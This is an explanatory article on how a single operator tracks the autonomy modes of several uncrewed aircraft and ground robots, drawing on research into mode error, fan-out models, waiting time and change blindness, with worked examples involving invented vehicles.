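# How one operator keeps track of the autonomy modes of many different uncrewed vehicles

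## What is an autonomy mode, and how does an operator lose track of one?

An uncrewed vehicle (UxV) is an aircraft, ground robot, boat or submarine that carries no crew. The x stands in for air, ground, surface or underwater. Some UxVs need a person at the controls the whole time. Others steer themselves for long stretches, and one person at one workstation may be able to look after several of them. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, a report on work for the US Air Force, write that the operator of a highly automated aircraft mostly monitors it and manages changes to a plan that software is already carrying out. Engineers call this work supervisory control. The supervisor sets goals, watches and steps in when something needs correcting, but does not steer continuously.

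An autonomy mode is the state that determines what a vehicle does by itself and what it leaves to the operator. It also determines what the operator's inputs do, so the same button press can have different effects in different modes. A supervisor has to know what each vehicle is doing by itself, which changes during a mission. An aircraft that was following a planned route a minute ago may now be circling or flying home.

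### Modes and levels of automation

Level of automation (LOA) is a narrower idea than mode. It describes how much of a task the machine does, from fully manual control to acting without the operator's approval. Researchers have proposed many scales, but three levels are enough for most purposes. Suppose bad weather closes part of an aircraft's route. Under manual control, the operator works out a new route and enters it. Under management by consent, the software proposes a new route, and the aircraft follows its old instructions until the operator approves. Under management by exception, the software also proposes a route, but the aircraft follows it after a set time unless the operator refuses.

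Consent and exception can look alike on a screen because both begin with a proposal, but if the operator does nothing, an aircraft under consent waits while one under exception goes ahead. An operator who wrongly believes that an aircraft is under consent will take time to think, and the aircraft will leave on a route that nobody has checked. An operator who makes the opposite mistake will see a sensible proposal and turn to other work, while the aircraft keeps waiting for approval.

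A mode usually combines levels for several tasks. In one mode, an aircraft might steer itself, change its route only with the operator's consent, and leave the camera to the operator. Two modes can also share a level and behave completely differently. For example, circling over a point and flying home to land may both need nothing from the operator. An operator who knows a vehicle's LOA may therefore still not know its mode.

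### Where the idea of mode error came from

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents in which people did something they did not intend, and he included mode errors in a general theory of such mistakes. He took the name "mode error" from early text editors, which had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a person who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and lost the ability to undo the damage. The person had typed what they intended but misjudged which mode the editor was in. Norman noted that people are prone to the same misjudgement with aircraft autopilots.

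A text editor changes mode only when its user does something. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline cockpits, argued that the idea of mode error needed extending to machines that act by themselves. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), they point out that an autopilot can change mode when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude, or to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe state. A pilot can then go wrong by failing to step in, as well as by pressing the wrong button. In this wider sense, a mode error is an action, or a failure to act, based on a false belief about the current mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, adds that such an error requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently from one mode to another.

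Mode awareness protects against these errors. Some writers define it as knowing only the current mode. Sarter and Woods define it more strongly, as the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, they take three questions that the aviation researcher Earl Wiener had heard on highly automated flight decks (what is it doing, why is it doing that, what will it do next) and add a fourth, which became the paper's title. The stronger definition suits vehicles that change mode by themselves, so mode awareness here means knowing which mode a vehicle is in, what it will do in that mode and what will make it change.

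An accident near Strasbourg in January 1992 shows how similar two modes can look. *Airbus A320-111*, a case history from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a small window in which the pilots of an Airbus A320 set their descent. In one mode, "-3.3" meant a slope of 3.3 degrees, while in vertical-speed mode, "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. The captain had briefed an approach at 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 and hit a mountain, killing 87 people. French investigators judged a mode error highly probable but could not prove it. According to the FAA's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (2022), the autopilot was "almost certainly" in vertical-speed mode, but the investigators could not rule out a fault in the button that switched between the two modes. Later displays showed the full "-3300".

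Sarter and Woods had twenty airline pilots fly a simulator mission with events chosen to test their knowledge of the automation, and questioned them during quiet phases and afterwards. When the scenario called for an aborted takeoff, 65% of the pilots did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling thrust, so they left it engaged. Only four of the twenty managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four explained that he had just followed the standard procedure. Some pilots could describe the mode settings accurately in the debriefing but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. The study provides rare direct evidence about mode awareness, whereas accident investigators have to infer what a crew believed. But the group was small and the scenario was designed to expose weak spots, so the percentages do not measure how often pilots go wrong on ordinary flights.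 The study also concerns only one aircraft at a time.

Sarter and Woods trace the problems to faulty mental models and opaque displays. A pilot with a faulty mental model has a wrong or incomplete idea of how the modes work and affect one another. An opaque display shows the automation's status as raw data that the pilot must interpret. Either can cause trouble with a single vehicle, and additional vehicles make both worse.

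### One operator, five vehicles

In this example, one operator is searching a valley for a missing lorry with three small aircraft, A1, A2 and A3, and two ground robots, G1 and G2. The aircraft look for the lorry, and the robots drive to anything that seems worth inspecting more closely. The vehicles are invented, and their modes are simpler than those of many real ones.

| Mode | Aircraft A1, A2, A3 | Ground robots G1, G2 |
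|---|---|---|
| Manual | The operator flies the aircraft | The operator drives the robot |
| Route | Flies through stored points; if the way is closed, proposes a detour and circles until the operator approves (consent) | Drives through stored points; if the way is blocked, proposes a detour and takes it after 20 seconds unless the operator refuses (exception) |
| Search | Chooses its own path inside an area that the operator has drawn | Not available |
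| Hold | Circles over a point | Stands still |
| Return | Flies to the launch site and lands | Drives back along its own track until radio contact is good, then stops |

The operator can order any of these modes, but vehicles also change modes without an order. A low battery or a lost radio link puts any of the vehicles into Return, and a vehicle that reaches the end of its route goes into Hold.

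The most obvious burden is on memory. The operator has to learn nine behaviours, five for the aircraft and four for the robots, and the conditions that start and end each one. The operator also has to remember which mode each of the five vehicles is in and keep that up to date, and the fleet can be in any of 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 2,000 combinations of modes. In the simulator study, pilots with less experience of automated cockpits tended to use a single strategy or mode over a wide range of circumstances, which Sarter and Woods thought might be a way of coping with complexity by ignoring part of it. An operator with five vehicles can do something similar by leaving them all in Route, but then loses whatever Search was meant to provide.

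The same mode name can also mean different things on different vehicles. In the table, Route puts an aircraft's detour under consent and a robot's under exception, and Return ends at the launch site for one type and possibly halfway down the valley for the other. Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021), in *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, reviewed how designers tell people which mode a machine is in and found no common terminology. Car displays use words such as "assist", "auto" and "manual", while robot interfaces use "inspection", "supervised", "supervisory" and "autonomous". Manufacturers who build vehicles separately have little reason to agree on names, and the person who supervises both vehicles is the first to face the differences.

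The vehicles also change mode independently of one another and of where the operator is looking. An operator can look away from A1 only because it performs acceptably without attention for some time, called its neglect time. Neglect time limits how many vehicles one person can handle, which is called the fan-out. But a vehicle that is performing acceptably may still change mode. Suppose that each vehicle changes mode at random, on average once every ten minutes. While the operator spends one minute on G1, the chance that at least one of the other four changes is 1 − e^(−4 × 1/10), or about 33%. With only one other vehicle it would be about 10%. The rate is an assumption, and real changes are less evenly spread. A hill that blocks the radio link can send all three aircraft into Return within seconds, and aircraft that took off together will run low on power together. Sarter and Woods observed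 that in cockpits the demands of tracking modes tend to increase when the crew is already busiest, and there is no reason to expect this to be less true of a fleet.

Researchers are much less certain how often operators lose track under these conditions than why they might. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues searched for studies on mode awareness published since 2011 and kept 103 after two rounds of screening. Only 16 came from research on people working with robots, and most of the studies took place in simulators or laboratories. Ruff and Calhoun report mode errors by people who supervised several simulated aircraft, but they infer those errors from a pattern in task performance. Most of what follows about fleets therefore extends cockpit findings, with support from indirect measures.

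### Three ways to lose track

An operator can be wrong about a vehicle's mode by missing a change, misunderstanding what the new mode does, or attributing the change to the wrong vehicle. Any of these errors can lead to the same mistaken command.

While the operator is steering G1 around a ditch, A2's battery runs low and A2 switches from Search to Return. Until the operator finds out, this is an unseen change, and the operator still believes A2 is covering its part of the valley. The error is an omission, since nobody sends A3 to fill the gap. Norman thought errors of this sort were the hardest to catch, because people discover a slip by seeing a mismatch between what should have happened and what did, and an action that never took place leaves little to see. Sarter and Woods describe a fatal case. Before an airliner crashed at Bangalore in 1990, the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because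 the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, the selection also switched the autopilot into a mode that left the engines at idle. On their reading, the pilot did not expect a mode change and so did not look for one, and the crew discovered it ten seconds before impact. Even a plain sign in the operator's view may not be enough, because people often miss a visible change when something else changes at the same time, an effect called change blindness.

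In a misreading, by contrast, the operator reads the display correctly but misunderstands what the mode does. Suppose G2 meets a fallen tree and a proposed detour appears on the screen, next to the word Route. The operator, who has spent the morning with the aircraft, assumes that Route means G2 will wait for consent and decides to study the map first. Twenty seconds later G2 sets off across soft ground. A larger or brighter label would not have helped, because the operator's mental model was wrong. The simulator study found a similar problem: about half of the pilots did not know what the automation would do when the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway failed during final approach, and they still could not explain it in the debriefing. Making every vehicle wait for consent would prevent this error. Sarter and Woods considered a strict form of that policy for cockpits,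 in which every member of the team, human and machine, must agree to each input before it takes effect. They saw that it could make the automation easier to predict, but they doubted that a system meant to reduce people's work should ask them to check everything. With five vehicles, one operator would have to handle all the requests for approval.

The wrong-vehicle failure can happen only when an operator controls more than one vehicle. Suppose a message reports that A3 has gone into Hold, but the operator has just been working with A1 and thinks the message is about A1. The operator now wrongly believes that A1 is circling and that A3 is still on its route. The operator can also send a command to the wrong aircraft, for example by ordering A1 home while A3 is selected on the screen. Norman's collection of slips includes a similar class, which he called description errors, where people performed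 the right action on the wrong object because their idea of the object was too vague to distinguish it from similar ones. One person, for example, put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with the same size of opening. Three identical aircraft symbols on a map are at least as easy to confuse.

Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the more everyday example of a universal remote control that switches off the television when its owner meant to switch on the DVD player. The owner knows what both machines are doing but has lost track of which one the remote is addressing, and that setting is itself a mode. A control station for several vehicles has the same kind of setting, so the operator has to keep track of the station's mode as well as those of the vehicles. Aviation Today notes that some people, including pilots, grew so tired of these errors that they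 went back to a separate remote for each machine. An operator with five vehicles cannot easily do the same, because separate stations would bring back much of the switching and clutter that a single workstation is supposed to remove.

Asking an operator which mode A2 is in reveals a false belief, but not whether the operator missed a mode change or attributed a message to another aircraft. An operator who names the mode correctly may still misunderstand what it does, which the experimenter can detect only by also asking what A2 will do next. Speed and accuracy scores, the most common measures in studies of several vehicles, cannot distinguish these three failures from one another, or from an operator who knew every mode but was too busy to act.

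## How many vehicles can one operator attend to, and what happens when a mode changes unseen?

An operator who supervises several vehicles attends to one for a while, then leaves it to run by itself and moves on to the next. The number of vehicles one operator can handle this way, called fan-out, depends largely on two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can run by itself before its performance drops too low, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must attend to it to bring its performance back up. Fan-out can be calculated from NT and IT with simple arithmetic.

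In the original tests of this arithmetic, researchers recorded how well vehicles performed and how long operators left them alone, but did not ask operators which mode they thought a vehicle was in. The durations were measured, but anything they imply about unseen mode changes is inference.

### From two durations to a number of vehicles

Take an aircraft with an IT of 10 seconds and an NT of 110 seconds. Once the operator turns away, 110 seconds pass before the aircraft needs attention again, and eleven interactions of 10 seconds fit into that gap. The operator can therefore handle eleven more aircraft of the same kind, or twelve in all. In general:

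fan-out = NT / IT + 1 = (IT + NT) / IT

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich derived the same formula from the share of an operator's time that one robot takes up. That share is IT / (IT + NT), here 10/120 or one twelfth, and fan-out is its inverse. Both derivations give an upper bound. They assume identical vehicles with independent tasks, and an operator who attends to one vehicle at a time, never arrives late and needs no time to decide where to go next.

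NT depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, plot how a robot's performance declines while its operator ignores it. NT ends when performance falls below a threshold the designer picks, so a stricter threshold keeps performance higher but shortens NT and reduces fan-out. Performance falls faster in a cluttered building than in an empty one, and the shape of the decline also depends on the mode. Crandall and colleagues assign NT and IT to an "interaction scheme", a form of autonomy together with its interface. A robot that can switch between joystick control and following waypoints therefore has two pairs of values, and a change of mode replaces one pair with the other.

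### Why neglect time was hard to measure

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) measured NT without an operator by putting a simulated robot at a random place in a maze, giving it a random goal and timing it until it stopped making progress. This made NT look longer than it was in use, and the results did not fit the observed fan-out, for three reasons. Videotapes showed that people redirected robots when they saw trouble ahead, before the robots got stuck. People also did not trust the robots to sort out small problems, so they set nearby goals that they thought the robots could reach. Finally, Olsen and Wood had no good measure of how far a robot's activity overlapped with the operator's attention to it.

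They replaced it with activity time (AT), which runs from an operator's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their fan-out is AT / IT, and the two durations are related by

AT = O × IT + NT

where O is the fraction of the interaction during which the vehicle is also working. A car moves while its driver steers, so O is close to 1, NT is close to zero and one driver can manage one car. A factory robot does nothing while someone sets it up, so O is 0, but it may then run for months. With O = 1 the formula becomes (IT + NT) / IT, the same as before. With O = 0 it becomes NT / IT, one vehicle fewer, because the vehicle receiving attention is not working. For the aircraft above that is the difference between twelve and eleven. For a vehicle whose NT is only as long as its IT, it is the difference between two and one.

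Interaction time was harder still to measure, because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood divided it into monitoring the robots and choosing one, recalling that robot's situation, working out what it should do, and entering the command. Only entering the command is easy to time, so they gave each person 18 simulated robots, far more than anyone could use, and took the average number in motion as the fan-out. They divided activity time by this fan-out to estimate interaction time, and called the result interaction effort. Some early participants had collected their pay without trying, so Olsen and Wood ran the main tests as races between eight people, with cash prizes.

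The races used three kinds of robot with identical controls. If the fan-out equation was right, interaction effort should have been the same for all three, since it should depend on the interface, not the robot. In the first test, with obstacles covering 35% of the maze, the averages were as follows.

| Behaviour at an obstacle | Activity time | Fan-out (robots in motion) | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|
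| Stops | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Plans a path round it | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |

The differences in effort were not statistically significant. When Olsen and Wood reduced the obstacles to 22%, the fan-out for the planning robots rose to 9.09. A smaller display that forced people to scroll raised the effort by 25% to 46%, as expected of a worse interface. These results are reasonable but indirect support for the equation, because the effort figures were calculated from it. A prediction that effort stays constant is also weaker than a prediction of fan-out from separately measured values.

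The equation fitted less well when Olsen and Wood varied the speed of the bouncing robots. As speed increased fivefold, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, and effort, which should not have changed, fell from 3.51 to 2.53. They attributed the drop in effort to monitoring and recall, which take less time when fewer robots are running. If they are right, IT grows with the size of the fleet, and a fan-out calculated from one or two vehicles will be too high. Keeping track of modes is presumably part of monitoring and recall, but each simulated robot kept one behaviour for a whole run, so the experiment did not test whether operators miss changes of autonomy mode.

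### A test for mixed fleets

A fleet of aircraft and ground robots has no single NT or IT, so the formula does not apply to it directly. Crandall and colleagues check each vehicle separately. While the operator is away from vehicle i, there must be time to attend to every other vehicle once, so for every vehicle i:

NT of vehicle i ≥ sum of the ITs of all the other vehicles

With N identical vehicles this becomes NT ≥ (N − 1) × IT, which is the fan-out formula again.

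To measure the values, Crandall and colleagues had forty students drive simulated robots through mazes. Each time a student finished with a robot, the software kept them away from it for a set interval of between 5 and 60 seconds, while they drove a second robot or did two-digit sums. Performance was scored as progress towards the goal divided by the most progress possible at full speed. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots following a list of waypoints still scored about 40%. Robots that students steered by joystick, or told only what to do at the next junction, had dropped to zero or nearly zero.

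They repeated the exercise with a real robot in a condemned building, and the eight participants played Tetris instead of doing the sums. The robot often misjudged its own position, so it did not always drive to the waypoints people had marked. While the operator was attending to the robot, junction-by-junction instructions now produced better performance than waypoints, although the waypoint robot still coped better with neglect. In simulation, waypoints had been better throughout. A designer who took NT from the simulator could therefore have put the wrong figures into the test.

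Crandall and colleagues also predicted how quickly teams of three simulated robots would collect nine goals. With 13 people, they measured the junction scheme and a more autonomous one, in which the operator marks a place and the robot finds its own way there. Another 24 people then ran the four possible mixtures of the two schemes. The predictions were close except in complicated mazes where at least two of the three robots needed instructions at every junction. In those cases, people finished much faster than predicted because they stationed the robots in different parts of the maze and ignored any robot that had no goal nearby. Even so, the predicted ranking of the four teams almost matched the observed one. The teams mixed modes but not vehicle types, and each robot stayed in its assigned scheme, so the study shows that the method can compare fixed configurations.

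### One unseen change in the valley

The search team from the earlier example has three aircraft, each with an IT of 10 seconds and an NT of 110 seconds, and two ground robots, each with an IT of 20 seconds and an NT of 60 seconds. The vehicles and figures are invented.

| Vehicle | IT | NT | Time the other four need | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each aircraft | 10 s | 110 s | 60 s | 50 s |
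| Each ground robot | 20 s | 60 s | 50 s | 10 s |
| A2 after an unseen change | 10 s | 30 s | 60 s | −30 s |

The team passes at first, although the ground robots have only 10 seconds to spare. Suppose a software fault then drops A2 from Search into Route, with only enough stored points for 30 seconds of flying. Each 10-second visit lets the operator add enough points for another 30 seconds, but the other vehicles still need 60 seconds of attention between them, so the team fails. An operator who visits the vehicles in a fixed order gets back to A2 after 60 seconds, when it has already been circling in Hold for 30.

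The delay could easily be longer. The operator believes A2 is still in Search and can be left alone for 110 seconds, so they have good reason to spend that time on the ground robots and check A2 last. If they used the full 110 seconds, they would find that A2 had been idle for 80 of them.

An operator who knew about the change could still manage the team. *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003) used an earlier, looser rule, which counts a team as workable if the shares IT / (IT + NT) add up to no more than 1. The valley team scores 0.75 before the change and about 0.92 after it, so it still passes. The looser rule ignores timing and can pass a team for which no schedule exists, but this team does have a workable schedule. The operator visits the vehicles in the order A2, G1, A1, A2, G2, A3, which takes 80 seconds, and then starts again. A2 never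 waits more than 30 seconds and the ground robots never wait more than 60. The stricter test fails the team because it allows each vehicle only one visit per round. The operator has to have seen the change for this schedule to be used, since they would otherwise have no reason to visit A2 twice as often.

### Switching and waiting

The discussion so far has assumed that the operator moves between vehicles instantly. Crandall and colleagues noted that people need some time to grasp a robot's situation when they return to it, and that its performance may keep falling during that time, but they left a closer study of the delay to later work. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, credit Goodrich and colleagues with adding these switch costs to the fan-out model, and Cummings and colleagues with adding waiting times.

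Switching time matters most when a team has little time to spare. While G1 runs alone, the operator switches five times, once to each of the four other vehicles and once back to G1. If each switch adds s seconds to the interaction times, G1 passes only if 50 + 5s ≤ 60, so s can be at most 2 seconds. The schedule that accommodates A2 leaves no slack for the ground robots, so any switching time makes it fail.

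Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, estimated a switch time of about 1.7 seconds in a simulation with identical robots. With that switch time, the valley team would pass with 1.5 seconds to spare. The estimate includes only the time people took to choose which robot to attend to next. An operator moving from an aircraft to a ground robot may also have to recall what Route means for a different machine, which the experiment did not require.

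Waiting time (WT) is the time a vehicle spends performing badly before or while the operator helps it. Crandall and Cummings distinguish waits during an interaction, waits in a queue and waits caused by a loss of situation awareness, which is the operator's grasp of what is going on. Suppose A2 has run out of stored points and is circling. If the operator knows this but is busy steering G1 out of a ditch, A2 is waiting in a queue. If the operator has not noticed, A2 is waiting because of lost situation awareness. Quicker controls or more capable vehicles would shorten the queue, but they would do little for an operator who does not know that A2 needs help.

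Waits in the queue and waits from lost awareness enter the formula as an addition to interaction time, in a version that Crandall and Cummings credit to Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

For an aircraft with a neglect time of 110 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds, an average wait of 10 seconds cuts the fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle, from 12 to 6.5.

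Crandall and Cummings tried both formulas on 12 people who each ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. In eight-minute sessions, the robots collected objects from an unexplored maze, and the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States each time a robot picked something up. The operator lost a point for each robot still in the maze at the end. The first three columns of durations below are their averages in seconds, and the last three are calculated from those averages.

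| Robots | IT | NT | WT | Fan-out without WT | Fan-out with WT | Robots working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

People collected more objects as the team grew from two to six robots and no more after that, but they also lost more robots once they had six. Crandall and Cummings put the true fan-out, the number of robots one operator can manage, between four and six. The formula without waiting time gives a different fan-out for each team size, because people with few robots returned to each one sooner, which shortened its measured neglect time (NT). The formula with waiting time gives estimates that vary less but are far too low.

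The simple formula gives a figure below the best-scoring team size in most rows, but slightly above the number of robots working at any moment in every row. The latter measure is close to what Olsen and Wood counted. This is one reason a fan-out figure means little without its definition. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) reviewed earlier studies in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. They cite operators who handled up to 12 cruise missiles, an estimate of five for combat aircraft attacking air defences, and a claim of eight for self-coordinating munitions whose abilities did not yet exist in service. They found such figures hard to compare because the studies differed in their levels of automation and in what they counted as control.

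The waiting times in the table are the closest this literature comes to measuring the time lost to unseen changes. With eight robots, each one waited about half the time. A robot that had reached its goal had in effect gone from driving to standing still. Some operators must have noticed this but been busy, and others must have missed it. A status report beside each robot's button announced a completed task, which should have helped. But Crandall and Cummings timed the wait from the robot's arrival until the operator responded, so their data cannot show how much of it came from lost awareness. To separate missed arrivals from delays by busy operators, an experimenter would have to find out what the operator knew at the time, for example by stopping the task to ask.

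Even a perfect measure of these waits would miss some failures of mode awareness, because a wait counts only while a vehicle is performing badly. When G2 starts a detour on its own while the operator thinks it is standing still, it is making good progress, so no wait is counted.

An operator at the fan-out limit also has no time to check on vehicles that seem to be fine. Whetten and colleagues had eight people each run six simulated bomb-sniffing robots alone, and each person actively controlled 3.47 robots on average. People working in pairs actively controlled only 2.19 each, but the number of bombs found per person did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Whetten and colleagues concluded that maximising fan-out need not maximise performance, and a further simulation suggested that operators with some spare capacity could do better than operators at their limit. The bomb searches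 involved small groups and only five buildings, where extra robots could add little, but they show that people can run fewer robots without a clear loss. Operators could use the spare time to check modes.

### What the operator thinks a vehicle can do

Olsen and Goodrich noted in 2003 that NT depends on trust, because people step in sooner when they doubt a robot. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue that NT therefore mixes the time a robot can operate by itself with the time a human estimates it can. In their model, the robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and the fan-out people achieve falls further below that bound as the gap between the two times grows.

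A rough calculation, which is not their equation, shows how the gap can matter in either direction. If each aircraft has an IT of 10 seconds and can run alone for 110 seconds, one operator can handle at most 12. A cautious operator who returns to each aircraft after 50 seconds has time for only five others in between, and so can handle six. A trusting operator who leaves each aircraft for 200 seconds can still attend to all 12, but each one works for only 120 of every 210 seconds, so on average about seven are working. This operator also seems to have 90 spare seconds in every round, which could make the workload look comfortable.

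Perkins and colleagues compared their model with the two most common older ones in a validation study. Both older models overestimated fan-out, as the researchers had predicted, and the new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) describes a second study, in a new test setting where the environment, the robots' behaviour and the interactions all added uncertainty. The new model was again more accurate. After calibration for measurement error, its predictions also stayed within a bound, which the older models' predictions lacked.

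Perkins's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports three successive experiments with the same overall result. Perkins concludes that the number of vehicles a person can supervise depends on how well the person's attention matches what the robots can do, not on the robots' autonomy alone. He also extends the model to commands sent to a whole group at once. Group commands make larger teams possible, but the operator can see less of what each robot is doing and has less control over it. Perkins both proposed and tested the model, so results from other laboratories would strengthen the case.

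The model has no term for modes, but an unseen mode change alters one of its two terms, the time a vehicle can manage alone. When A2 drops out of Search, that time falls from 110 seconds to 30, while the operator's estimate stays at 110. The operator may have judged A2's abilities in every mode perfectly and still be wrong by 80 seconds. An unseen change to a mode that needs less attention leads the operator to waste time on unnecessary visits. If the model is right, operators who are badly informed about modes should achieve a lower fan-out than well-informed operators with the same vehicles. A direct test would give two groups identical vehicles and show only one group the mode changes.

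### How fast the operator's picture goes stale

The fan-out models estimate whether an operator can return to each vehicle in time, but not how many vehicles have changed mode since the operator last looked. A simple calculation can give a rough estimate of that number.

Suppose that an operator looks at each of N vehicles once every T seconds, learns its mode at that moment and receives no alerts in between. Each vehicle changes mode at random, at an average rate of r changes per second. If t seconds have passed since the operator last looked at a vehicle, the chance that it has changed is 1 − e^(−rt). At a random moment, t is equally likely to be anything between 0 and T, and averaging over that range gives 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT). With N vehicles:

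expected number of vehicles with an unseen change = N × [1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)]

As in the earlier example, we assume that each vehicle changes mode once every ten minutes on average. If the operator takes 20 seconds to look at each vehicle, a full round of N vehicles takes T = 20 × N seconds.

| Vehicles | Time for one round | Expected vehicles with an unseen change | Chance of at least one |
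|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 s | 0.26 | 23% |
| 5 | 100 s | 0.39 | 34% |
| 8 | 160 s | 0.98 | 65% |
| 12 | 240 s | 2.1 | 91% |

Tripling the number of vehicles produces about eight times as many unseen mode changes. Each extra vehicle adds a mode the operator could be wrong about and lengthens the round of checks, so the operator's information about every other vehicle is older. While rT is small, the expected number of unseen changes grows roughly with the square of the number of vehicles.

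These figures are illustrative, and the rates do not come from any experiment. Doubling the rate of mode changes to one every five minutes nearly doubles the figure for four vehicles, to 0.49. Several other assumptions are also unrealistic, and some raise the result while others lower it.

The least realistic assumption is that there are no alerts. Most control stations could show a message when a vehicle changes mode, and an operator who noticed every message would have almost no unseen changes. Experiments on attention switching would be needed to estimate how many messages a busy operator misses. The figures in the table apply if the operator misses all of them.

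Operators do not check vehicles in strict rotation. A good one looks more often at vehicles that are likely to change mode, such as an aircraft with a low battery, so fewer changes would go unseen. But one difficult vehicle can occupy the operator for minutes. If steering G1 out of the ditch takes two minutes, each of the other vehicles has an 18% chance of changing mode during that time. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe checking a vehicle's health and status as "a distant, secondary task" for an operator busy with something more urgent, which suggests that long gaps between checks are common.

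The calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that one look is enough to learn a mode. An operator who misunderstands what a mode does can read its label on every round and still be wrong. The calculation is also slightly too pessimistic because it counts a vehicle that has changed mode and changed back, even though the operator's belief about it is correct again.

Real mode changes come in bunches, as when a hill blocks the radio link to several vehicles. If each vehicle still changes at the same average rate, the expected number of unseen changes stays the same, but the operator has longer periods with an accurate picture and occasional moments when most of it is wrong.

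A fleet can pass every fan-out test while its operator has an outdated picture of the vehicles' modes. Twelve aircraft with an IT of 10 seconds and an NT of 110 seconds are exactly at the fan-out limit, and the operator takes 120 seconds to attend to each of them once. If each vehicle changes mode every ten minutes on average, the formula gives 1.1 vehicles with an unseen change and a 70% chance of at least one. If the changed vehicles still perform acceptably, neither the team's score nor any waiting time will reveal the problem.

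The operator could check modes separately from the longer interactions. If a mode label takes two seconds to read, checking every vehicle once a minute takes one thirtieth of the operator's time per vehicle, in addition to the one twelfth that each aircraft already takes. On these assumptions, the operator would have a more accurate picture of the modes, with about 0.4 unseen changes on average, but could attend to only eight vehicles instead of twelve.

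## Why do operators miss changes in one vehicle while attending to another?

How often an operator's picture of the fleet is out of date depends on how well people notice a change in one place while working in another, and how much they can reconstruct afterwards. Researchers have studied this with map icons, stuck robots and surveillance images, but rarely with autonomy modes, so most of the results are indirect evidence about mode awareness. The exceptions are two simulations in which a robot stopped operating autonomously and the operator had to respond.

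### How a change goes unseen

In the earlier case, A2 switches from Search to Return while the operator is steering G1 round a ditch. The label beside A2's map symbol changes, but the operator is watching G1's camera picture, so the label is at the edge of their vision. They may still notice, because a sudden flicker at the edge of a display usually draws the eye.

The flicker draws attention much less effectively when something else changes at the same moment. If a message window closes just as A2's label changes, the operator looks at the window or sees no single spot that stands out. *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays* (Durlach and Chen, 2003) lists eye blinks, screen flashes and moving windows among the events that can hide a change.

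A second later, nothing draws the eye to A2 any more. The word Return looks the same whether A2 entered that mode just now or an hour ago. Smallman and St. John (2005) point out in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* that displays of a military situation typically show only its current state, which gives little help to someone coming back from an interruption.

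When the operator returns to the rest of the fleet, they can discover the change only by comparing A2's label with the mode they remember. If they have forgotten that A2 was in Search, they will learn its current mode but not that it changed, or when or why. If they feel sure that A2 is still searching, they may not read the label at all. Such confidence is probably common, since Durlach and Chen note that people tend to overestimate their ability to detect changes.

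### Missed changes on an army map

Durlach and Chen tested 18 university students on a command display that the US Army already used. The map showed only the student's own unit, which never changed, and at most one other icon. That icon could appear, disappear, move, change colour to show a different side, or change symbol to show a different type of vehicle. A counter of incoming messages could also go up. Students clicked a bar as soon as they noticed a change and then picked it from a list.

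With nothing else to do, the students noticed every appearance and disappearance, nearly all colour changes, and about 90% of movements and counter increases. They missed about a quarter of the changes of vehicle type, and noticed only 53% when one detailed symbol replaced another. They took nearly eight seconds on average to report a counter increase, compared with 1.5 to 3.5 seconds for the other changes. A change to a mode label in small text is probably more like a counter increase than like a new icon appearing.

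From time to time, a window prompted the student to do a small job on the system, such as setting a reminder or sending a message. Students noticed only about half of the icon changes that happened during the job or just as its last window closed. This figure is rough because Durlach and Chen used just 11 such changes and showed each one to only eight or nine students. But in all 11 matched comparisons, detection was no better with the job than without it. The map also had only one icon to watch, so it was far simpler than a display for five vehicles.

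Detection fell more steeply in another experiment, which Durlach published in 2004. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) reports that people noticed 79% of changes in icon position under ordinary conditions, but only 37% when a distracting event, such as a window closing, happened at the same time.

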